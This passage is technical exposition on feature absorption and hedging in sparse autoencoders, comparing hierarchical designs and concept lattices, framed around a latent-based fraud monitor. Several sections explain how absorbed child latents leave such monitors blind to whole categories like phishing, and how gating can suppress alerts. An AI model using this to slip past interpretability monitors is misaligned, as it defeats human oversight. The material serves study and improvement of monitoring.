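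Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption lowers the loss. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent's encoder direction is $p - \delta c$, and the child's decoder direction is $c + \delta p$. On phishing, the parent latent has strength $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

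which is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $q_{\text{both}}$ of inputs contains parent and child, and a share $q_{\text{parent}}$ contains only the parent, the average penalty is

$$q_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + q_{\text{parent}}.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, if the child ever occurs. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, so the penalty on phishing falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must have length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

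The proof compares only solutions of this form and doesn't show that training will find the one with full absorption. To check this, the researchers trained a small autoencoder on artificial activations with four known features at right angles. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder's four latents matched them perfectly.

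The researchers then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 was now inactive whenever feature 1 was present, so this parent latent missed a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 0. The latent for feature 1 had a decoder direction that combined both features. The two independent features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in a larger artificial example with an autoencoder that keeps only the strongest latents.

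The parent latent does not always turn off completely. In another version, the strength of the parent feature varied slightly between inputs, and the latents activated as follows.

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent carries a fixed amount of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds a small correction when that amount is too small. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, which is close to the soft absorption measured in later studies of hierarchical autoencoders. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the child in all three cases. The effect was weaker when the child sometimes occurred without the parent. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent latent still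 had a strength of 0.67 when both were present.

### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues used spelling for their test on a real language model because a word's first letter is never in doubt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the new word and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

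No autoencoder's latents performed as well as the probes. When L0 was low, the letter latents had high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when active but missed many words. When L0 was high, the reverse was true.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on nearly all the S words in a sample prompt but inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead.

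This "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model was using this contribution. They ablated each latent in turn by setting it to zero, and measured how much this reduced the gap between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the gap by more than 6, enough to cut the odds of S against a typical other letter about 400-fold. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The large effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent before ablating it. To identify S as the first letter of "short", the model therefore used the S component of a latent that appears to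 be about a single word.

### How to measure absorption

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues count them in four steps:

1. A sparse probe finds the main latents for a letter, including both halves of a split such as "l" and "L".
2. The researchers collect the words on which all of these latents are inactive but the ordinary linear probe is right.
3. They estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on each of these words, using up to 200 words per letter.
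4. They count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe is right on 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the final test. The absorption rate is then 6%, even though the latents miss 15%. The other 90 may be ordinary errors or cases where several latents share the S direction, which this method doesn't count as absorption. The method also ignores partial absorption, so Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate.

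They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in autoencoders with more latents or a lower L0. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

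*SAEBench* replaced the ablation with a calculation that works in every layer. It adds up how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute $M$ and the other latents with positive contributions $A$, the absorption score for a word is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

If the main latents contribute 3 on a word and other latents contribute 7, the word has a score of 0.7. The original method would count it as zero because the main latents are active. The new score therefore includes partial and shared absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. The default settings also count every positive contribution, however small, so some of the score may come from latents whose directions overlap with the probe's by chance.

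The results agreed with the earlier trends. Across more than 200 autoencoders, the absorption score fell as L0 rose. Chance overlap is unlikely to explain this, because it should increase when more latents are active. The score also rose with autoencoder size in every design, though only slightly in one that trains nested groups of latents. These results come from Gemma 2 2B. The patterns were substantially different in the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model contains less information about spelling.

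*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses a still simpler method that needs no probe. It counts a token as absorbed if a latent for part of a letter's tokens is active and no latent for the whole letter is. In an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, 35% of the letter's tokens were absorbed by this definition. This figure is not comparable with the ablation rate, which requires evidence that the absorbing latent affects the output.

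### Feature hedging in narrow autoencoders

Absorption worsens with autoencoder size, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that small autoencoders have a different problem. When there are too few latents for all the features, a latent mixes in parts of other features that tend to occur with its own. They call this feature hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

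Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent, and 5 of 25 fraud texts are about phishing. If the latent points exactly along the fraud direction $p$, it rebuilds the other 20 perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on each phishing text, for a total of 5. If it tilts by about 13 degrees towards the phishing direction $c$, the error on each phishing text falls to about 0.55, and the error on each of the others rises to about 0.05. The total is about 3.8, so the tilted latent is better by the training formula. Its phishing component is about a quarter the size of its fraud component, which matches what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained such an autoencoder. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent the tilt, because phishing never occurs without fraud, so tilting doesn't make the latent active more often.

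Hedging can also occur between correlated features that don't form a hierarchy. If fraud texts often mention banks, a fraud latent may pick up part of the direction for banking. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one may include a negative amount of the other's direction, so it activates less strongly when both are present. Either effect could distort a monitor's results.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and kept training it. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They compared this shift with the shift along random directions, and with the shift in an identical autoencoder that received the same additional training but no new latents. Hedging was much more severe in autoencoders with 4,096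 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. Developers therefore can't avoid both problems by choosing the right size.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense, for cases where latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single direction for fruit, leaving the parent latent but not its children. By the paper's formula, this is beneficial only when at least two of the children are present in the same activation. The results therefore don't measure how often a parent latent stays inactive when one of its child concepts is present.

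### How reliable the measurements are

Researchers rarely know which features a language model has, so they judge autoencoders by indirect measures such as those in SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these and found that two failed. Both test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact, and at some settings their scores fell during training, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. Most of the other measures could not reliably separate similar autoencoders. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each, a different variant scored best on several measures for each starting point.

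The audit left out the absorption score because the score measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the audit gives no evidence for or against it. Until someone runs the same tests on the absorption score, small differences in it between two autoencoders deserve little trust.

The absorption measures use sparse probing to choose a letter's main latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that when probes could use five latents, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. A good result from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful latents. This matters less for the "short" case, where ablation showed that the absorbing latent affected the model's answer.

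Artificial data lets researchers test autoencoders against known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known feature directions. They arranged 10,880 of these features into 128 trees, where a child feature could be present only if its parent was. They then trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and compared each latent with the feature it matched best. The best autoencoder design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974. As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell, as in Gemma Scope.

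Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so the gap must come from the autoencoders rather than from nonlinear features. Absorption would explain part of the gap, especially the low recall at low L0. But the study includes no absorption score, and hedging should also occur because these autoencoders have only one latent for every four features. The result is consistent with absorption but doesn't show how much of the gap absorption causes.

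The evidence that absorption exists is strong, since the proof, the toy model and the ablation all support the same mechanism. The trend with L0 is also well supported, because it appears under three different measures. The absorption rates are much less certain. Most of these studies share an author, Chanin, who also contributed to SAEBench, so they are not fully independent.

### The effect on a flat feature list

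Suppose a monitor tracks a fraud latent that misses 5% of fraud. If the misses are random, the chance that three phishing messages all escape is 1 in 8,000. But if the missed cases are phishing messages that a phishing latent has absorbed, all three escape, and so does every later message of the same kind. A criminal could benefit from this gap without knowing anything about the monitor.

A latent's top examples do not reveal the gap, because the latent is inactive on the absorbed texts. The top examples of the S latent are words that start with S, as they would be if it activated on all such words. Finding the gap requires starting from labelled examples of the concept, preferably of many kinds, and looking for those on which the latent is inactive.

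Adding the child latents to the list could close the gap, and later sections consider monitors that do this, but it is hard to know which ones to add. A phishing latent would be an obvious candidate, but nobody looking for a detector of S words would choose a latent labelled "short". Similarly, part of the fraud direction might be in a latent that appears to be about gift cards or a particular bank. An ordinary linear probe for fraud avoids this problem because it reads the original activation, which still contains the fraud direction.

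Nearly all the measurements concern spelling, though, and harmful content may behave differently. The word "short" always starts with S, but a model may represent fraud on some tokens of a phishing message and not on others. In the toy model, absorption weakened when the child sometimes appeared without its parent, so it could be milder for fraud than for letters. But the incentive for absorption applies to any parent and child, and Grandien and colleagues found both full and soft absorption in autoencoders trained on images. Finding out how often a fraud latent misses phishing would require measuring it directly, with labelled examples of each kind of fraud.

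## Sparse autoencoders designed to learn hierarchies

Since 2025, several groups have tried to counter absorption by changing the training objective or the encoder so that general latents stay active alongside specific ones. Some designs also store a parent for each latent, which provides a ready-made hierarchy. Most of the designs reduce absorption, but their hierarchies are often shallow, and some link latents with unrelated meanings as parent and child.

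### Nested groups of latents

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes how training measures reconstruction error. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and required the early ones to rebuild the activation without the later ones. Their autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had five nested groups: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors,

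$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

The earlier fraud example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the fraud latent is in the first group, the phishing latent is in a later one, and the activation for a phishing text is $p + c$. If the fraud latent is active, the first group reconstructs $p$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If the phishing latent absorbs the fraud direction and the fraud latent turns off, the full set still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the first group's squared error rises to 2, so absorption raises the loss.

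Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its latent for female names was still active on both.

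On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

The nested groups may bring back a different problem, feature hedging. The first group is in effect an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, and Chanin and colleagues found severe hedging in autoencoders of that size. Its general latents may therefore mix in parts of their most common children. The order of the latents also suggests only that early ones are more general, not which of the later ones belong under fraud.

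### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one after another. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained. At each step it picks the latent whose direction $d$ has the largest dot product with the residual $r$, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

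$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d^\top r)\,d.$$

Since $d$ has length 1, the new residual is perpendicular to it, so the next latent describes something the last one left out. This fits the geometry Park and colleagues described, in which a child equals its parent plus a perpendicular part.

Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but distorted the similarities between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarities, unless the siblings were very similar. It also gave better reconstructions than other designs at the same sparsity on four vision models. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for studying certain structures and do not claim it is a better autoencoder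 in general.

Tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *Tree SAE* compared several designs on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary autoencoder. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions, but its latents were harder to interpret. Grandien and colleagues also found that it gave the best reconstructions on CLIP, but they found no parents among its latents with their usual method. A different method produced some links, but only 3% of them led from a more general latent to a more specific one.

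A possible reason is that the parent is not always the best match for an activation. The phishing activation $p + c$ has a dot product of 1 with the fraud direction $p$, but 1.41 with the combined direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. If the autoencoder has learned a latent with the combined direction, matching pursuit picks it first, which leaves no residual, so the fraud latent stays inactive. Large autoencoders have room for many such latents, which may be why the success on 20 artificial concepts did not carry over.

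### A small autoencoder for each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built the hierarchy into the network in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their design, H-SAE, has a top-level autoencoder for general concepts, and each of its latents has its own small autoencoder for more specific ones. H-SAE follows the same geometry, with the lower-level latents supplying the part that distinguishes, for example, corgis from other dogs.

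The top-level autoencoder keeps its $K$ strongest latents. For each of these, the network maps the activation into a small subspace, finds the strongest child there, and maps the result back. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{j} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j h) \right),$$

where $j$ runs over the active parents, $V_j$ maps into the subspace of parent $j$, and $U_j$ maps back. The children of inactive parents are never computed, so the additional levels cost little, and a child can never be active without its parent. The loss also includes a tenth of the error that the top level leaves by itself, which encourages the parents to be meaningful and not just to switch groups of children on.

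Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary autoencoder at all the sizes they tried, and they report that its latents were at least as easy to interpret. One parent latent was active on words for marriage, including Serbian and Hindi ones, and had children for engagement, marriage and divorce. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, so this parent represents a shared topic rather than a more general concept.

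### A forest of linked autoencoders

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four sparse autoencoders together on the same activations from Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders had 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, each with a target L0 of 50. Most latents have one parent in the next smaller autoencoder, so the latents form a forest, or collection of trees.

Two changes to training tie children to their parents. An additional term in the loss penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions:

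$$\Big\| z_{\text{parent}}\, d_{\text{parent}} - \sum_{\text{children}} z_{\text{child}}\, d_{\text{child}} \Big\|_2^2.$$

Training also replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children in a random 5% of cases, so the two have to be roughly interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the lowest similarity have no parent.

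In this design, child latents repeat their parent's content instead of adding to it. On a phishing text, a fraud latent in a small autoencoder might contribute $p$, while a phishing latent in a larger one contributes $p + c$. Each autoencoder has its own sparsity target, so the two latents don't compete for a place among the active latents. This should remove the incentive for absorption between levels, though latents within one autoencoder can still absorb each other. The drawback is that about 200 latents are active per token, and they describe the same activation four times.

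Luo and colleagues compared the forest with links they inferred between separately trained autoencoders. Parents and children in the forest were active together more often, and a language model rated more of the forest's links as meaningful. Reconstruction and interpretability were about as good as in ordinary autoencoders. In one tree, a latent for science, technology and research had a child for scientific disciplines. That child had separate children for the words "science" and "scientists" and for names of disciplines such as biology and physics.

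### Why activation coverage accepts false parents

Researchers have mostly used activation coverage to find a feature's parents in sparse autoencoders that do not store them. Coverage is $\Pr(P > 0 \mid C > 0)$, where $P$ and $C$ are the activation strengths of the candidate parent and the child on a token, and a pair passes if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. *Tree SAE* argues that a true parent should pass this test but that many false parents also pass.

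One false parent was active on 20% of all tokens. Its direction was close to the one in which the model's activations vary most, and it had no recognisable meaning, but it had perfect coverage of many narrower latents with clear meanings. Chance alone cannot explain this, because a latent active on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of an unrelated latent's activations. But general properties of the model's activations, such as their size, could make a very common latent active wherever many others are.

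The other example was a latent for time, active on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. It had three children according to the coverage measure. Two were active on specific kinds of time expression, but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on these words, but the coverage formula counts any activation above zero. Both examples come from the autoencoders the paper proposes, which force some pairs to have perfect coverage, but the paper also reports an unrelated pair with 98% coverage in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

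Their remedy is a second test, the reconstruction condition. If $d^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept, the score of a pair is

$$S = \min\left(d^{*\top} d_{\text{child}},\; d^{*\top} d_{\text{parent}}\right),$$

so both latents must point partly along $d^*$ for the score to be high. In the fraud example, the direction for phishing is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. A fraud latent with direction $p$ and a phishing latent with direction $c$ each have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. If the time latent is at right angles to the direction for political parties, that pair scores 0, however well the political latent fits.

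The true direction is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by training a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child latent is active. The probe therefore learns what the latent responds to, which may not match any concept a person would name. The child's encoder direction would be easier to obtain, but training pushes it away from the parent's decoder direction, so using it would give even true parents low scores.

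The reconstruction condition also fails when used alone. For a latent active on "Monday", a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second among all latents by similarity to the probe, and the time latent ranked third, although the prefix latent would make a worse parent. The paper suggests using coverage to exclude latents that are similar but not general enough.

### How Tree SAE enforces both conditions

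The Tree SAE design arranges its latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent either to a parent in an earlier layer or to the root of the tree. Latents under the root behave normally. For all others, a gating rule sets the child to zero if its parent is inactive:

$$z^*_{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} z_{\text{child}} & \text{if } z^*_{\text{parent}} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

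This guarantees 100% coverage by keeping the child inactive whenever its parent is inactive, which could weaken a monitor. If the fraud latent in an ordinary autoencoder fails to activate on a phishing message, the phishing latent may still activate and alert the monitor, but under the gating rule both would be inactive. H-SAE has the same weakness.

The loss encourages parents to be active. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, it adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer. Suppose the child's concept is a vector of length 1 and its parent points in an orthogonal direction. The child can reconstruct the vector alone, so an ordinary loss would be zero and training would not change the parent. In a Tree SAE with two layers, the first layer would leave an error of 1. If the parent had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child's concept, that error would fall to 0.5.

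*Tree SAE* includes a proof along these lines, which assumes that the two latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. The proof rules out unrelated parents, but it allows a parent that has taken over the child's concept, because the loss is lowest when the parent points exactly along that concept. Having several different children should limit this problem in practice, since the parent cannot match them all, but the proof covers only one child.

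A fixed tree would leave many latents unused, because a child of a rarely active parent has little chance to learn. Every few thousand steps, training therefore moves children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a higher reconstruction error per child, calculated as the total error on tokens where the parent is active divided by its number of children. In a test with four layers, this step reduced the share of permanently inactive latents in one layer from about 8% to almost zero.

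The researchers trained each design on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with about 24,600 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. To measure hierarchy, they sampled 100 parents from the more active half of the latents and trained a probe for each child. They counted a pair as hierarchical if parent and child were both among the five latents most similar to the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than ordinary, Matryoshka or matching pursuit autoencoders, even when the researchers looked for children by shared activation instead of using the stored tree. Tree SAEs also had about as little absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders, with better reconstruction. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases of the parent.

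The measure closely follows the condition the loss was designed to satisfy, so it favours the design. Even so, the paper acknowledges that the stored tree still contains pairs that violate the reconstruction condition, and that the design has more inactive latents than others.

### What a meaningful hierarchy requires

Each of these groups chose its own measure of success. Grandien and colleagues instead drew up a list of requirements from earlier work on taxonomies and autoencoders, and applied it to six designs that others had proposed. The first requirement is that each latent have a clear meaning. Their measure is the similarity of the images on which it is active:

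$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, \mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the latent's strength on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e_i$ is the image's activation vector. A latent for poodles should score higher than a latent for animals, so $s_m$ also serves as a measure of how specific a latent is. The table gives the other requirements, with $P$ for the parent's strength and $C$ for the child's.

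| Requirement | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Children are more specific than their parent | Share of links where the child has the higher $s_m$ | $s_m(\text{parent}) < s_m(\text{child})$ |
| Siblings resemble one another | Average similarity of their most typical images | Mean cosine over pairs of siblings |
| An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage | $\Pr(P > 0 \mid C > 0)$ |
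| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images where this holds, if both are active | $\Pr(P \ge C \mid P > 0,\, C > 0)$ |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images with an active child | $\Pr(\max C > 0 \mid P > 0)$ |
| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation with the strongest child, if any child is active | $\rho(P, \max C)$ |

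The last requirement detects soft absorption, in which both latents are active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. The researchers expect the requirements on strength to hold on average, not for every image. For example, a model may be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

They checked the measures of meaning on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose classes people have arranged in a hierarchy. The child was more specific than the parent according to $s_m$ in 94% of the hierarchy's links, so the measure agrees well with human judgement there.

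Only H-SAE stores a hierarchy among the designs they tested, so for the other five they built one afterwards. They used a method that Wittenmayer and colleagues published in *CFM* (2026), which computes a weighted form of coverage,

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\, P > 0,\, C > 0} C(x)}{\sum_{x:\, C > 0} C(x)},$$

and draws a link if the result is above 0.9. The weights make weak activations of the child count for less. If a phishing latent has strength 5 on nine texts where the fraud latent is active, and strength 0.5 on a tenth where it is not, plain coverage is 90% but weighted coverage is 99%. The parent's strength has no influence, however, so this method would still accept the time latent as a parent of the political one.

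Grandien and colleagues then removed from the graph any latent whose children made up more than 5% of all latents, which excludes the most extreme false parents. They also removed very small trees and links that skip a generation, but let a latent keep several parents.

### How six designs compare on images

Besides H-SAE, matching pursuit and the Matryoshka design with nested groups, the comparison included an ordinary autoencoder and two other designs. One is a Matryoshka variant that adds up the reconstruction errors for different numbers of active latents, from the 64 strongest to all of them. The other, from Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divides the latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. In the version that Grandien and colleagues trained, the smallest group had the lightest penalty, so training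 pushed its latents less strongly toward zero.

All the autoencoders had about 6,140 latents. The table shows average results over three training runs on CLIP.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Group penalties | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested groups | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
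| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these hierarchies have only two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka variant with nested sparsity, which in one case placed birds above chickens, and chickens above roosters, hens and eggs. But about 1,700 of the variant's latents shared more than half of their activations with their closest sibling, so some of this depth may come from near-duplicates.

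Surprisingly, the ordinary autoencoder's children were usually more specific in meaning than their parents, and siblings resembled one another. But its parents were often active without any child, and the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly related. The group penalties brought no clear improvement. Both Matryoshka designs had more consistent activations, but the one with nested groups mostly learned general latents, and its children were no more specific than expected by chance.

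H-SAE had the opposite problem from the ordinary autoencoder. Its parents and children were reliably active together, because the design requires it, but in nearly all its links the child was less specific than the parent. For example, one parent was active on images of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that subject, and one had no recognisable subject. This may be partly because H-SAE keeps one child for every active parent, even if none of them fits the image. The result conflicts with the readable examples that Muchane and colleagues found in text, and could be due to the images or the training settings as much as the design.

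Soft absorption occurred in every design that produced a hierarchy. The average correlation between parent and child was positive in each design, but each also had many parents with a negative correlation. The 0.9 threshold had already excluded most pairs with full absorption, so the graphs can't show how common it was.

This study used only images. CLIP and DINOv2 process whole pictures. The third model, Gemma 4 E2B, also handles text, but the autoencoders received only its activations for image patches. The main patterns were similar in all three models, which suggests that the patterns depend more on the autoencoders than on their inputs. This is still only indirect evidence about fraud and phishing in text. The study also left out the feature forest and Tree SAE.

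### A comparison on text

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tested both designs on text, in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with their own design, AG-SAE, which allows a latent to have several parents. A link had to pass three tests. The relation between parent and child had to hold on new text, the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, and a language model that did not know which design the link came from had to judge that the labels of parent and child made sense together. The middle column of the table gives the results for links with a single parent, and the last column gives the results for all links.

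| Design | Absorption | Links with sensible labels | Links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, graph built afterwards | 51% | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka, graph built afterwards | 13% | 30% | 25% |
| Feature forest | 10% | 57% | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| AG-SAE | 9% | 77% | 70% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but the worst parent-child links, although it had clearly outperformed its rivals in its developers' test. The two studies used different models and criteria. *Tree SAE* also mentions that Gemma 2 2B benefits from different settings than GPT-2 small, so tuning may explain part of the difference in results. Still, the results show that low absorption doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy, because a parent can be active whenever its child is and still be unrelated to it.

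AG-SAE's lead deserves some caution, because two of the three tests resemble its training criteria. AG-SAE evaluates a child's parents as a set. All the parents must usually be active when the child is, and together they must match the child's contribution better than smaller or different sets do. In one example, the parents of a latent for appellants, the people who appeal a court's decision, were latents for expressions about appeals, the word "appeal" and its relatives, and the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child was active. Phishing could have both of its parents in such a graph, which the feature forest, H-SAE and Tree SAE do not allow.

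The design also uses the links it finds to undo absorption. Suppose a phishing latent has absorbed the fraud direction $p$, so that it points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength 1.41. If the graph lists fraud as its parent, training can transfer the shared part back without changing the reconstruction, leaving the fraud latent with strength 1 along $p$ and the phishing latent with strength 1 along $c$. One round of this on an ordinary autoencoder reduced its absorption from 42% to 28%.

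### Enforcing a hierarchy or recovering one

Building the hierarchy into training guarantees that children are active only with their parents, but H-SAE and Tree SAE show that this guarantee can mean little. A rigid tree also has to include latents that don't belong in one. The feature forest assigns a parent to 80% of the latents outside its smallest autoencoder. In AG-SAE, which can leave latents out of the hierarchy, 65% of latents have no links.

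A graph built after training can leave latents out and allow several parents, but its quality depends heavily on the method used to build it. Shen and colleagues tested two methods on the same set of latents. When they chose each link separately, as is usual, 35% of the relations with several parents held on new text, compared with 66% when they searched for whole sets of parents. They also used a simpler method to build the graph for the Matryoshka autoencoder, which may explain why the ordinary autoencoder beat it in their comparison.

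The more serious limitation is that absorption hides links from a later search. If the phishing latent has fully absorbed fraud, the fraud latent is never active on phishing, so coverage is zero and the search will not connect the two. A monitor would then lack the link that could have shown that its fraud latent is incomplete. Matryoshka training is a compromise that reduces absorption without deciding in advance which latents belong together. Grandien and colleagues suggest another compromise, fixing the upper levels of the hierarchy during training and discovering the lower ones afterwards.

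With either approach, developers may have to check the hierarchy again whenever they retrain the autoencoder. Grandien and colleagues' graphs had similar sizes and depths across training runs, but they may not have contained the same concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that Matryoshka training does not ensure that the same useful latents return in another run or at another level of sparsity.

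## Concept lattices built from attributes that people name

Formal concept analysis derives a hierarchy from a table that records which objects have which attributes. People choose the objects and attributes, and a calculation determines which concepts exist and which are more general. Rudolf Wille developed the method in the early 1980s from lattice theory, which dates back to the 1930s. Researchers have since used it to argue that language models contain concept lattices. But the calculation produces a lattice from any table, so the argument depends on how well a table taken from a model matches independent facts about the world.

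### From a table to a lattice

The table shows, in simplified form, the attributes of four ways to get money from a victim: a phishing email, a fake invoice, an investment scam and a ransomware request, in which a criminal locks the victim's files with malicious software and demands payment.

| | Money | Deception | Impersonation | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | × | × | × | |
| Fake invoice | × | × | | |
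| Investment scam | × | × | | |
| Ransomware request | × | | | × |

Such a table is called a formal context. It has a set of objects $G$, a set of attributes $M$, and a relation $I$ that contains the pair $(g, m)$ if object $g$ has attribute $m$.

Two derivation maps, both written with a prime, lead from one side of the table to the other. For a set of objects $X$, the map gives the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes $Y$, it gives the objects that have all of them:

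$$X' = \{m \in M : (g,m) \in I \text{ for all } g \in X\}, \qquad Y' = \{g \in G : (g,m) \in I \text{ for all } m \in Y\}.$$

The phishing email and the fake invoice, for example, share the attributes money and deception. If we look for all objects with both attributes, we also get the investment scam.

A formal concept is a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X' = Y$ and $Y' = X$. The set of objects $X$ is its extent, and the set of attributes $Y$ is its intent. The investment scam has every attribute that the phishing email and the fake invoice share, so any extent containing those two must also contain the scam. Every deceptive object in the table also involves money, so any intent that includes deception must also include the money attribute.

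To find all the concepts, we can work out which attributes each possible group of objects shares. The phishing email on its own has money, deception and impersonation, and the ransomware request on its own has money and malware. No other object has all the attributes in either set. Any other non-empty group without the ransomware request shares money and deception. A group that combines the ransomware request with anything else shares only money. The empty group counts as sharing all four attributes, since it contains no object that lacks one. This gives five concepts.

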